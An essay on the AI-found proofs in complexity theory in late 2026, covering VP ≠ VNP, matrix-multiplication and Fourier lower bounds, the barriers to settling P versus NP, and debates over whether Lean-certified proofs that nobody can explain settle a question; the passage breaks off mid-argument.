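Suppose the rows of a table are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 if not. The table's permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant proved that computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

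The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. You can subtract one row from another without changing the determinant, and repeat this until most of the table is zero. The same step can change the permanent. If both rows of a table are 1, 1, the permanent is 2. Subtracting the first row from the second turns the second row into 0, 0 and the permanent into 0. For a 20-by-20 table, the determinant takes several thousand operations this way, whereas the definition of the permanent involves about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The best known methods for the permanent of an n-by-n table take about 2ⁿ operations, which is about a million for n = 20 and 10³⁰ for n = 100.

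VP is the class of polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute. Each member is a sequence of polynomials, one for each n, whose number of variables, degree and circuit size grow at most polynomially with n. The determinant is in VP. To get a member of VNP, you start with a polynomial in VP, choose some of its variables, set them to 0 or 1 in every possible way, and add up the results. If you choose 50 variables, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms. Valiant showed that the permanent is complete for VNP in any number system where 1 + 1 isn't 0. If small circuits could compute the permanent, they could therefore compute all of these sums. Proving that they can't compute the permanent would prove that VP ≠ VNP.

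#### How large the circuits must be

Anthropic proved that the circuits need size at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3). Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is the same but with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow slightly faster than any polynomial. 2^((log n)^(4/3)) equals n^((log n)^(1/3)), which is like a polynomial whose exponent grows with the cube root of log n. In OpenAI's bound, the exponent grows with the fourth root.

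The following table shows how large n must be before each bound overtakes some ordinary polynomials, with constants of one and base-two logarithms:

| Polynomial | Anthropic's bound is larger when n exceeds | OpenAI's bound is larger when n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 2⁸ = 256 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 |
| n³ | 2²⁷, about 134 million | 2⁸¹, about 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| n¹⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

For n = 1,000, Anthropic's formula gives a minimum of about 2.9 million gates, and OpenAI's gives about 214,000. A table of that size has a million entries, and the circuit has to use all of them, so OpenAI's formula adds nothing at that size. The best known methods need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, a number with 302 digits, so there is still a huge gap between what the theorem proves is necessary and what known methods require. The theorem matters because it rules out circuits of every polynomial size, which nobody had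 done before.

The result also answers Valiant's original question about turning permanents into determinants. For two rows this is easy, since the permanent of the table with rows a, b and c, d equals the determinant of the table with rows a, −b and c, d. For larger tables you can use a bigger determinant, but the new bound shows that the number of rows it needs eventually grows faster than any polynomial in n.

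#### How the proofs work

Experts could describe the general strategy within a day. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof adapts Volker Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum", a theory that compares algebraic objects by what happens when you combine many copies of them. This adaptation splits the problem into two cases, and the proof handles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalisation.

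The rank of a table is the number of rows you need to build all the others by adding and subtracting multiples. The table of the numbers 1 to 9 above has rank 2, because the third row is twice the second minus the first. Rank arguments usually show that each gate in a circuit can raise the rank of some table only a little, so a circuit that produces a table of high rank must have many gates.

Diagonalisation means constructing something that differs from every candidate on a list. Turing's program D, which does the opposite of whatever H predicts, is the classic example. Aaronson thought that the proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI looked similar, in that both first compress a computation in a complicated way and then diagonalise. Arguments of this general shape often run as follows, though the two proofs will differ from this sketch and from each other in the details:

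1. Suppose that small circuits can compute the permanent.
2. The permanent is complete for VNP, so small circuits can also compute every other sum in VNP, however many terms it has.
3. Use this to compress some computations, so that circuits of a certain size can do work that would normally need larger ones.
4. Define a polynomial that differs from everything circuits of that size can compute. If the compression gives it a circuit of that size, this is a contradiction, so the assumption in step 1 was wrong.

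Most of the difficulty is probably in the compression. Aaronson called it "highly nontrivial" and stressed how little of it he understood so far, whereas he described diagonalisation as the oldest trick in the book. Many people had expected a proof to look quite different. Aaronson writes that neither proof follows Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's long research programme, which aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. Complexity theorists will therefore recognise many of the ingredients, so the proofs should be easier to learn than if they had relied on that programme.

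Both proofs came with Lean certificates. Three days later, Zhang (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that no mathematician had yet fully checked Anthropic's proof. An internal version of Claude had found the proof, written the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom Zhang quotes from *New Scientist*, said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. On 3 December, *Quanta Magazine* explained the theorem to a general audience and said it was mainly of interest to complexity theorists for now.

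Having two proofs may help readers understand the theorem. Zhang notes that the proofs share some ideas and differ at some key points. Where they differ, a reader can see that a particular step isn't the only way to reach the result. The second proof adds little to our confidence in the theorem, because Lean has already checked both.

### Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform

The next day OpenAI published two more lower bounds, this time for problems that computers solve constantly. One is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices. The school method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer combines n products. In 1969 Strassen reduced this to about n^2.807. Many small improvements had lowered the exponent to 2.371177 by August 2026, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25.

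The November result shows that nobody can reduce the exponent further with ordinary arithmetic. Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity that any circuit that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, this is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the school method. Gasarch had wondered whether 2.25 might be the best possible exponent, but it had never occurred to him that someone could prove it. The proof doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

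Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was even more surprised. Many of his colleagues had been sure that the exponent was 2, and he hadn't expected proving that it was above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

The other bound is for the Fourier transform, which takes N measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and finds how strong each of N frequencies is. Since the 1960s the standard method has taken about N·log N operations. OpenAI proved that the minimum is about N·(log N)^(1/2) if each operation just adds multiples of two earlier values. For a million measurements, this is about 4.5 million operations instead of 20 million, ignoring constants and some smaller factors. In October OpenAI had only reduced the exponent of log N from 1 to about 0.9999999999999.

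Neither Aaronson nor Gasarch mentions a Lean proof of these two lower bounds. Aaronson assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. This is reasonable given the companies' good record, but it relies on their reputation, much as people trust a famous mathematician. He also wrote that it "might take us years" to understand the solutions now arriving.

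### Proofs that arrived with an explanation

Some AI results were much easier to follow because people had worked on them before the announcement. One is the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the value changes on average when you flip that bit. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that if the polynomial has degree d and its values vary by more than some fixed amount, then at least one variable has influence of at least about 1/d⁶, however many variables there are. If the degree is 10, some variable must have an influence of roughly one in a million or more, ignoring constants, even if there are a trillion variables.

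The theorem implies that, for questions about random data, a quantum computer can't need vastly fewer reads of its input than an ordinary one. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after reading its input T times. The probability that it answers yes is then a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary program can imitate the algorithm by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the probability hardly changes. On most inputs, the number of bits the program has to read is polynomial in T.

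The startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof with an internal Claude model and announced it in early November, with a Lean certificate. By 8 November, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had written what Aaronson called a "beautiful-looking exposition". Aaronson believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. He hadn't understood it himself, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. The company had told him about the proof several weeks before announcing it, so the explanation took longer than the dates suggest.

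The second case concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose you want to connect a set of towns by cable, and you know the cost of each possible link. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier methods came extremely close to this speed, but only one that makes random choices had achieved it. The researchers write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas entirely, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They carefully verified the proof, then simplified and clarified it before posting the paper.

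Aaronson doesn't mention a Lean proof of this result, so readers rely on three people who checked the argument and can answer questions about it. Mathematics normally worked this way before 2026, except that here the authors didn't come up with the main ideas.

Anthropic did something similar with two other problems in October. One of them, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the best methods took about n² steps, and many people believed no method could do much better. An Anthropic model found the key idea for a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and for a slightly faster way to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The company paid Josh Alman and Virginia Williams to write up the proofs instead of publishing them raw. Aaronson sees problems with both approaches, because OpenAI's releases start a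 race to explain messy proofs, which may be thankless work, and Anthropic's approach lets a private company choose which mathematicians present its results.

### Where the difficulty came from

| Result | Lean proof | Early explanation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique games conjecture | Yes | Moshkovitz's talks, after about three weeks | Poor writing and an unfamiliar code |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Yes, with a weaker bound | Simpler proofs, within two days | Extra work to get a better running time |
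| VP ≠ VNP | Yes, for both proofs | Outlines of the strategy, the next day | Probably the compression step |
| Matrix multiplication and Fourier bounds | None mentioned | Could take years, according to Aaronson | Unclear |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes | Exposition ready within days of the announcement | Little for experts |
| Minimum spanning trees | None mentioned | In the paper itself | Little after the rewriting |

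A lot of the trouble came from poor writing, which people and AI systems could often fix. The unique games paper was nearly unreadable in October, but Astra could explain parts of it on the first evening.

Some proofs were also harder than necessary because their goal was the strongest possible result. O'Donnell and Kintali simplified the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis by accepting a slower algorithm. The same approach might work for VP ≠ VNP. Any bound that grows faster than every polynomial is enough, so a proof without the exponent 4/3 could be shorter.

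Unfamiliar ideas took longer to absorb. Moshkovitz could not have understood why the new code works from better prose alone. She needed weeks of study with other specialists to produce her map of the proof, but the result was a construction with a name and a purpose, which other people can learn.

None of the proofs experts have described so far looks like the Pythagorean triples proof, which has a huge number of cases and no idea behind them. The unique games proof has a new code, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs have a strategy that fits into a few sentences. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect which proofs people chose to study. We know much less about the many October results that no team of specialists has studied.

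A shortage of willing readers may keep more of these proofs obscure than mathematical difficulty does. In a 23 November dialogue on the blog Computational Complexity, loosely based on a real dinner conversation, Fortnow says he can't get excited about reading the new proofs. He doesn't feel he needs to check them, because Lean has verified most of them, and if he wanted to prove a related theorem he could ask ChatGPT to adapt the old proof.

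## Whether a proof that settles P versus NP would be unreadable

Even if few people want to read the autumn's proofs, complexity theorists would surely want to read one that settled P versus NP. Whether they could follow it might depend on which answer it proved. A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that no fast algorithm solves an NP-complete problem, whereas a proof of P = NP could present a single algorithm that does. The usual axioms of mathematics might be too weak to prove either answer.

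### Three barriers to proving P ≠ NP

Complexity theorists have shown that several broad kinds of argument can't prove P ≠ NP. They call these results barriers, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) dates the three main ones to 1975, 1994 and 2008.

The 1975 barrier is relativization. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every machine an oracle, a box that instantly answers one kind of question. Suppose the oracle determines who wins from any position in any board game that ends after polynomially many moves. You can turn every problem in NP, even one whose checker consults the oracle, into a question about such a game. One call to the oracle solves it, so with this oracle P = NP.

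P and NP differ with other oracles. Suppose the oracle hides at most one secret string of each length, and only answers whether a given string is secret. You can prove that a secret string of length 100 exists by showing it, but finding it could take about 10³⁰ questions. For a suitable choice of secret strings, no polynomial-time program can tell which lengths have one.

So an argument that works equally well with every oracle can't settle P versus NP. This rules out plain diagonalisation, in which you build a program that, on its kth input, simulates the kth polynomial-time program and gives the opposite answer. Diagonalisation proves that some problems solvable in exponential time are not in P. But if someone refined it into a proof of P ≠ NP, using only the fact that one program can simulate another, the same proof would work with the board-game oracle, for which P = NP.

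In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural proofs barrier, an obstacle to proofs about circuits. *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes a typical method affected by the barrier, in which every function gets a score. A single variable or its negation scores at most 1, and joining two functions with AND or OR gives at most the sum of their scores. A function that scores 1,000 therefore needs a formula in which variables appear at least 1,000 times in total. The goal is to show that the score of some NP problem grows faster than any polynomial in the input size.

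The trouble is that one high score forces many others. Take your high-scoring function f and a completely random function g, and let h be the function that is true exactly where f and g differ. Then f is the same as

(g and not-h) or (h and not-g)

so at least one of these four pieces has at least a quarter of f's score. Each piece, taken by itself, is a completely random function. So at least a quarter of all functions score at least a quarter as high as f.

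If you can also compute the score quickly from a table of the function's values, you have a fast test that many random functions pass and no function with a small formula passes. But cryptographers have functions with small formulas that they believe no fast test can distinguish from random ones. A lower bound of this kind would prove them wrong. So the natural proofs barrier, unlike relativization, depends on an unproved belief about cryptography.

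Algebrization, the 2008 barrier, concerns a trick that gets around relativization. You can turn logic into algebra by writing "x and y" as xy and "not x" as 1 − x. A formula then becomes a polynomial, which you can evaluate at numbers like 7 that don't stand for true or false. Around 1990 complexity theorists used this to prove IP = PSPACE, which means that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof doesn't work with every oracle. Fortnow gives a recent example. Every problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly has an interactive proof, but Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle with which this is false.

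Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the algebraic trick isn't enough to settle P versus NP. They let machines also consult a polynomial version of the oracle, so that the algebra still works, and found that P and NP can be equal or different depending on the oracle. In a comment on *Barriers to snarky blogging*, Aaronson says this rules out roughly the arguments that relativize plus those that use the algebraic trick. The boundary isn't sharp. The PCP theorem also relies on such polynomials, but whether it falls under the barrier depends on exactly how machines may consult the oracle.

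### What the barriers mean for readers

The barriers restrict the kind of argument that can work, but not its length. A proof that avoids all three could be five pages long. If every line of an argument would still hold with any oracle, it can't prove P ≠ NP, even if it runs to a billion lines of Lean.

Relativization could help people find a starting point in a proof they can't follow. Suppose you had a Lean proof of P ≠ NP. You could redefine its machines so that they can all consult the board-game oracle, then compile it again. The new statement is false, so the proof has to break somewhere. Most of the breaks would probably be trivial, and an AI system could patch them, but it couldn't patch them all. The remaining breaks would be in steps that use some special property of ordinary computation, and complexity theorists would want to read those steps first.

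The barriers make it more likely that a proof will contain new ideas, because they rule out so many familiar ones. But new ideas usually just make a proof take longer to learn. Specialists needed about three weeks to map the unique games proof, including its strange new code.

How long a problem has been open is also a poor guide to the length of its proof. In October OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. Such zeros would have been especially troublesome exceptions to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. According to 凤凰网, the proof was 8 pages long. Bill Banks wrote a 19-page explanation, Bryce Kerr shortened the proof to 6 pages, and Ben Green of Oxford shortened it to 5.

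The Stanford number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman wrote that proofs like this strongly suggest P ≠ NP, because they are hard to find but easy to check. This is weak evidence, because an AI system found the proof, and people's failure to find something doesn't show that every algorithm would be slow.

An AI system may also replace many cases with an idea. Suppose you want to colour every point of the plane so that two points exactly 1 apart never match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four colours aren't enough, using a network of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later cut to 509. OpenAI's model proved that five colours aren't enough either. It showed that any colouring with five colours would lead to one whose coloured regions are fairly well behaved, and that no such well-behaved colouring exists. Gasarch had wrongly assumed that the model had found a bigger network.

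### What the VP ≠ VNP proofs suggest

In June Fortnow wrote that relativization rules out simulation and diagonalization as ways to settle P versus NP. The two AI proofs that small algebraic circuits can't compute the permanent appeared five months later, and both end with a diagonalization. Aaronson thinks the diagonalization should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. A diagonal argument constructs one particular function, so it doesn't need a property that many random functions share. He expected the proofs to avoid some algebraic version of relativization too, but couldn't yet explain how, and one of his readers asked whether such a version exists.

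Fortnow was right about diagonalisation on its own. The new proofs suggest it may still be useful as the last step of a longer argument, as long as an earlier step fails relative to some oracles. Nobody has found such a step for P ≠ NP.

The algebraic bound doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits because algebraic circuits must meet a stricter requirement. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that an algebraic circuit must produce the right formula whatever numbers you put in, while an ordinary computer only has to handle 0s and 1s and can use any method. For example, x and x² are different polynomials, but they agree at 0 and 1.

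Boolean circuits can also work on individual digits. The permanent equals the determinant modulo 2, so a circuit can quickly find the last binary digit of a whole-number table's permanent by computing the determinant. Nobody knows a quick way to get all the digits, but the algebraic proofs don't rule one out.

Even a Boolean version of VP ≠ VNP would fall short of showing that NP problems need large circuits. Computational Complexity explains that any circuit in VP can be rebuilt with depth at most about (log n)², which is around 400 for n = 1,000,000. The Boolean version would therefore say that polynomial-size circuits of that depth can't count the solutions to NP problems. Showing that NP problems need large circuits requires a stronger claim, that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can't even tell whether a solution exists. Fortnow concluded that P versus NP remains "far out of reach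 for man or machine". Quanta Magazine wrote more cautiously that it is still unknown whether the algebraic result has any implications for P versus NP.

### If P = NP

Suppose an AI system produced a program that seemed to solve every clique problem quickly. You could check each list of names it found. If it only answered yes or no, you could still get a list by removing people one at a time, asking whether a large enough clique remained, and putting a person back whenever the answer was no. So you could use the program and trust its lists without any proof.

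Tests can't show that the program is fast on every input, or that it is right when it finds no solution. P = NP is a claim about all inputs, so it needs a proof, and that proof could be unreadable even if the program were short. A practical program might also help find that proof. You could use it to search for a Lean proof of under a million lines that the program always runs in polynomial time, and then have Lean check the result.

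A program that works well in practice wouldn't by itself settle P versus NP. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could coexist with software that works well on all the problems people care about. Breaking a widely used encryption scheme wouldn't settle it either. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that AI could find shortcuts for the problems behind modern encryption even if P ≠ NP.

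#### Levin's universal search

Levin, who discovered NP-complete problems independently of Cook, also described a program that finds solutions about as fast as any program can. For cliques it works like this:

1. List every possible program, starting with the shortest.
2. Run them all side by side, giving each program of L bits a 1/4ᴸ share of the computer's time. There are 2ᴸ programs of that length, so together they get 1/2ᴸ, and the shares for all lengths add up to the whole.
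3. Whenever a program outputs a list of names, check it. Stop at the first list that passes.

If any program finds cliques quickly, so does this one. Apart from the time it spends checking lists and switching between programs, it is slower than the best program only by a fixed factor. If the best program is 1,000 bits (125 characters) long, the factor is 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². The factor is the same for every network, so it doesn't affect whether the running time is polynomial.

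If P = NP, Levin's search already finds a solution in polynomial time whenever one exists, but it is useless in practice. It would take about 10⁵⁹⁶ seconds to do a job that takes the best program a microsecond, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The search also never stops when there is no clique to find. If P = NP, you could safely give up and answer no after some polynomial number of steps, but you would need more information to know how many.

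Cook allowed for a nonconstructive proof of P = NP, which would show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. Even then, Levin's work would give us an explicit method for finding solutions. We could then have a program that a student can understand and an unreadable proof that it runs in polynomial time. Running the program couldn't help confirm the proof, because it would take too long to finish on any interesting input.

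#### Algorithms that nobody can use

A constructive proof could also produce a useless algorithm. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's new algorithm for 3-SAT just tries every assignment when the formula is small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Some people have discussed whether a version of it could help in practice, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that it will never beat CDCL, a standard method in practical solvers.

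An even more extreme case came at the end of November, after rumours that Anthropic could quickly factor large numbers and so break much of the world's encryption. Quanta Magazine reports that the company then announced an attack on a different, little-used encryption method. The attack needs a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

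### If the axioms can't settle it

Gödel showed that any reasonable list of axioms for arithmetic leaves some statements independent, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. P ≠ NP might be one of these. It would still be true or false, but no proof from those axioms could settle which. A fair summary, from a comment on Aaronson's *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?*, is that nothing supports the idea that P ≠ NP is independent, but nothing rules it out either.

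Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi showed in 1991 that if somebody proved independence with standard techniques, there would be an algorithm for satisfiability (the general version of 3-SAT) whose running time is very close to polynomial, as Urquhart (2008) summarises their result in *If "NP is not in P/poly" is barely true*.

The standard techniques for showing that Peano arithmetic can't prove a true statement depend on how fast functions grow. Peano arithmetic can't prove some true statements of the form "for every k there is a number with a certain property", because the smallest such number grows too quickly with k. You can put P ≠ NP in this form. It implies that for every k there is a formula on which the first k candidate programs all fail if you stop them after about nᵏ steps, where n is the formula's length. If Peano arithmetic can't prove this because the failures come so late, then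 at least one of those programs works on each formula shorter than the first one on which they all fail.

Suppose nᵏ steps are enough until formulas reach length A(k), where A is the tower of powers from Friedman's result about trees. Then n⁵ steps would be enough for every formula whose length has fewer than 19,729 digits. The functions that Peano arithmetic can't handle grow much faster than A, so P ≠ NP would be only barely true.

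Most complexity theorists believe that satisfiability is far harder than this, so they have reason to doubt that anyone will prove independence in this way. The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT were a surprise, but their running times are nowhere near polynomial. Someone could still find a new technique for proving independence, or P ≠ NP could be independent even if no one can prove that it is. Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* surveys several other results.

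Levin's search could also conceivably run in polynomial time even though no proof of this from the axioms exists. In all these cases, the only unreadable proof people might face is a proof of independence, which they could formalise and check like any other theorem.

### How soon, and in what form

Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof that settles P versus NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine", mainly because nobody has a workable approach. He wrote this in June and repeated it in December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The only way we know to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general is to simulate them. He writes in Computational Complexity that other approaches, including circuit complexity and algebraic geometry, have stalled well short of the full power of such algorithms. In December he compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together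 to get to the moon. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

Aaronson used to sound similar. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he answered the question of when a proof might come with "decades, centuries, millennia, who knows?" He also thought that Mulmuley's programme was the only approach that even tried to deal with the biggest known obstacle. But on 25 November he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". One reason was OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, since he had thought that problem might be almost as hard as P versus NP. He was also struck that AI was simply answering old questions that people had expected to understand clue by clue.

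The day before, he had written that he had no idea whether the proof would come in a day or a year. His confidence that P ≠ NP has changed much less than his view of the timing. It fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and rose to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

A reader called Patrick objected to Fortnow's December post, arguing that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days. He said Fortnow's confidence is therefore like confidence that people wouldn't solve P versus NP in hundreds of years. Patrick imagined someone a few centuries ago declaring the Kepler conjecture hopeless because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement of spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it, using many techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it.

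I think this is a strong reply to the claim that a proof is a lifetime away, but it doesn't show that one is near. It assumes that AI research will include inventing new techniques, which Fortnow doubts. Gasarch suggests in Computational Complexity that within ten years AI could prove everything that known techniques can prove, after which people or machines would need new ideas. He also admits that his forecasts have been poor. In 2006 he expected a proof of the unique games conjecture by 2011, and in January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years.

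The autumn's results count against part of Fortnow's case. In June he saw a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problem that AI had just solved and the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. By the end of November, AI systems had solved two of those problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. They had also proved lower bounds that experts had thought were decades away.

But none of these bounds covers general algorithms, so his main point still holds. Fortnow suggested that people start with something "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP, such as proving that no algorithm solves satisfiability in quadratic time. An AI proof of that result would be better evidence for Aaronson's view than another theorem about algebraic circuits.

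The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis makes P = NP slightly more plausible, because it shows that experts can be wrong about how hard 3-SAT is. However, Computational Complexity explains that even a subexponential algorithm for every NP problem would require a much faster method for 3-SAT than OpenAI's. The exponent in that method's running time would have to grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01, whereas the exponent in OpenAI's grows almost as fast as n.

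Fortnow also predicted in June that any proof of P ≠ NP will follow "the right intuitive approach, not a formalistic one". The evidence so far mostly supports him, since people could quickly outline the strategies of the VP ≠ VNP proofs and even of the Riemann proof.

*117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a more formalistic approach, a public website where AI agents have been working on P versus NP since 22 November and a claim counts only if Lean accepts it. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas and refuted five claims. Maier sees no sign in these numbers that the answer is any closer. A collection of lemmas can keep growing without getting past the relativization barrier.

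A proof with an intuitive idea could still be hard for any one person to follow. A reader of Fortnow's June post suggested that the shortest proof of P ≠ NP may combine ideas from three or four very different areas of mathematics, and that perhaps no human is an expert in all of them. Specialists could then divide the checking, as they do with long human proofs, but each would have to take the other parts on trust or spend years learning them.

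## Whether a certified proof that nobody can explain is enough

If complexity theorists had a Lean-checked proof of P ≠ NP that none of them could explain, they would have to decide whether it settled the question. Some computer scientists and mathematicians have argued that such a proof would not be enough, either because there would still be reasons to doubt the theorem or because mathematicians wanted more than to know that it was true.

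### Belief as a social process

The oldest of these arguments began as an attack on attempts to prove that computer programs are correct. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out that mathematicians rarely get their confidence from formal logic. A mathematician with a new proof looks for someone who will listen to it. If it convinces people, the mathematician writes it up and referees review it. Readers then put the proof in their own words, generalise it and use the theorem in other proofs, and if nothing goes wrong they gradually come to trust it. Nobody does this with a long formal verification, so De Millo and colleagues thought that people could only believe one "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all.

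Applied to theorems, the argument is:

1. People have good reason to believe a theorem only after others have read its proof, restated it and used it.
2. Nobody will read a very long formal proof.
3. So a very long formal proof gives nobody good reason to believe a theorem.

Premise 1 goes too far, as one of their own stories suggests. An American team and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same object in topology. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both badly wanted to. Opinion shifted towards the Americans only when a third team got the same answer. A proof checker would have rejected at least one of the two proofs, and both were the kind of long calculation that people check poorly.

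The paper also predicted that an automatic verifier would never report success on a complex real-life program. Researchers have since used proof assistants to verify a C compiler and the core of an operating system. Leslie Lamport, who answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor* the same year, later wrote that it had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions from them. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan agreed in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) that proof is a social activity, but saw no conflict between that and formal verification.

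The checks on the Riemann proof fit De Millo and colleagues' view of how trust should build up, because people scrutinised the statement and the checkers instead of the proof. Both are short enough to read, and people reuse the checkers for every other theorem.

### Understanding as the aim

The mathematician William Thurston made a different argument in 1994. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, held that mathematicians succeed when they help people to understand and think about mathematics. People new to computers, he remarked, sometimes print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want it. He listed seven ways to think about a derivative, including as a slope, as a speed and as what you see when you magnify a curve more and more. The differences between them start to disappear once you write down a formal definition. His view gives this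 argument:

1. The aim of mathematics is human understanding.
2. A certified proof that nobody can explain adds very little to it.
3. So such a proof doesn't achieve the aim of mathematics.

This is a good argument, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Premise 2 also needs the words "very little", because just knowing the answer can help people find an explanation.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. He was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained that he announced a great theorem in geometry with "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published the proof. So he was defending insight that came with too little proof, the opposite of a Lean certificate that nobody can explain. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician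 of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Informal explanations might satisfy him but leave other people unsure what they could rely on.

### Specification

Two of the three people who wrote the 1979 paper returned to the subject after OpenAI's October release. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution" and argue against machine-checked proofs under three heads. The first is specification:

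1. Lean checks a formal statement, which somebody has translated from an informal question.
2. Lean can't detect a mistake in the translation.
3. So a Lean certificate doesn't show that the intended theorem is true.

Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had taken for granted that solids have no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed about a century to find the right definition.

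Both premises are true, but the conclusion holds only until somebody checks the statement. The history of Euler's formula also shows that mathematicians examining one another's work can miss the same kind of mistake for decades.

Checking a statement takes far less reading than checking a proof. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean files for the ten results that OpenAI published in August. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. However, the statements contained 218 definitions of their own, including ones for Turing machines and NP, when they could sometimes have used Mathlib's. A reader has to check that each one matches the usual meaning.

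Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge whether that version was right. They are correct that a person has to make the final judgement, but that judgement can still be very safe. P ≠ NP takes about six lines to define, and experts can read, test and argue about those lines before anyone has a proof.

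Their main example shows what happens without such preparation. One of the August results was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups. Within a day, a critique claimed that the groups in the proof failed a condition that the conjecture requires. Other people found an apparent error in the critique, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Four weeks later the dispute was still going, and some participants had asked language models who was right.

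But according to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has already checked that the groups satisfy it, and only the other definitions remain in doubt. A specialist in the area who also knew Lean could have read the 223-line statement in an afternoon, though properly checking the definitions might take days. OpenAI's records listed the files as reviewed by AI agents.

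Mathematicians have begun to organise these checks. In August, Tao announced a public registry for Lean proofs (*Palomar*, 2026). It is meant to help people tell whether a proof uses extra axioms and whether its formal statement matches the informal claim. Some researchers check their own statements. AI agents produced the proofs in *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The human author chose the questions, read the main text in full and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

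### Regress

DeMillo and Lipton's second argument asks who checks the checker:

1. To trust a Lean check, you have to trust the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and so on.
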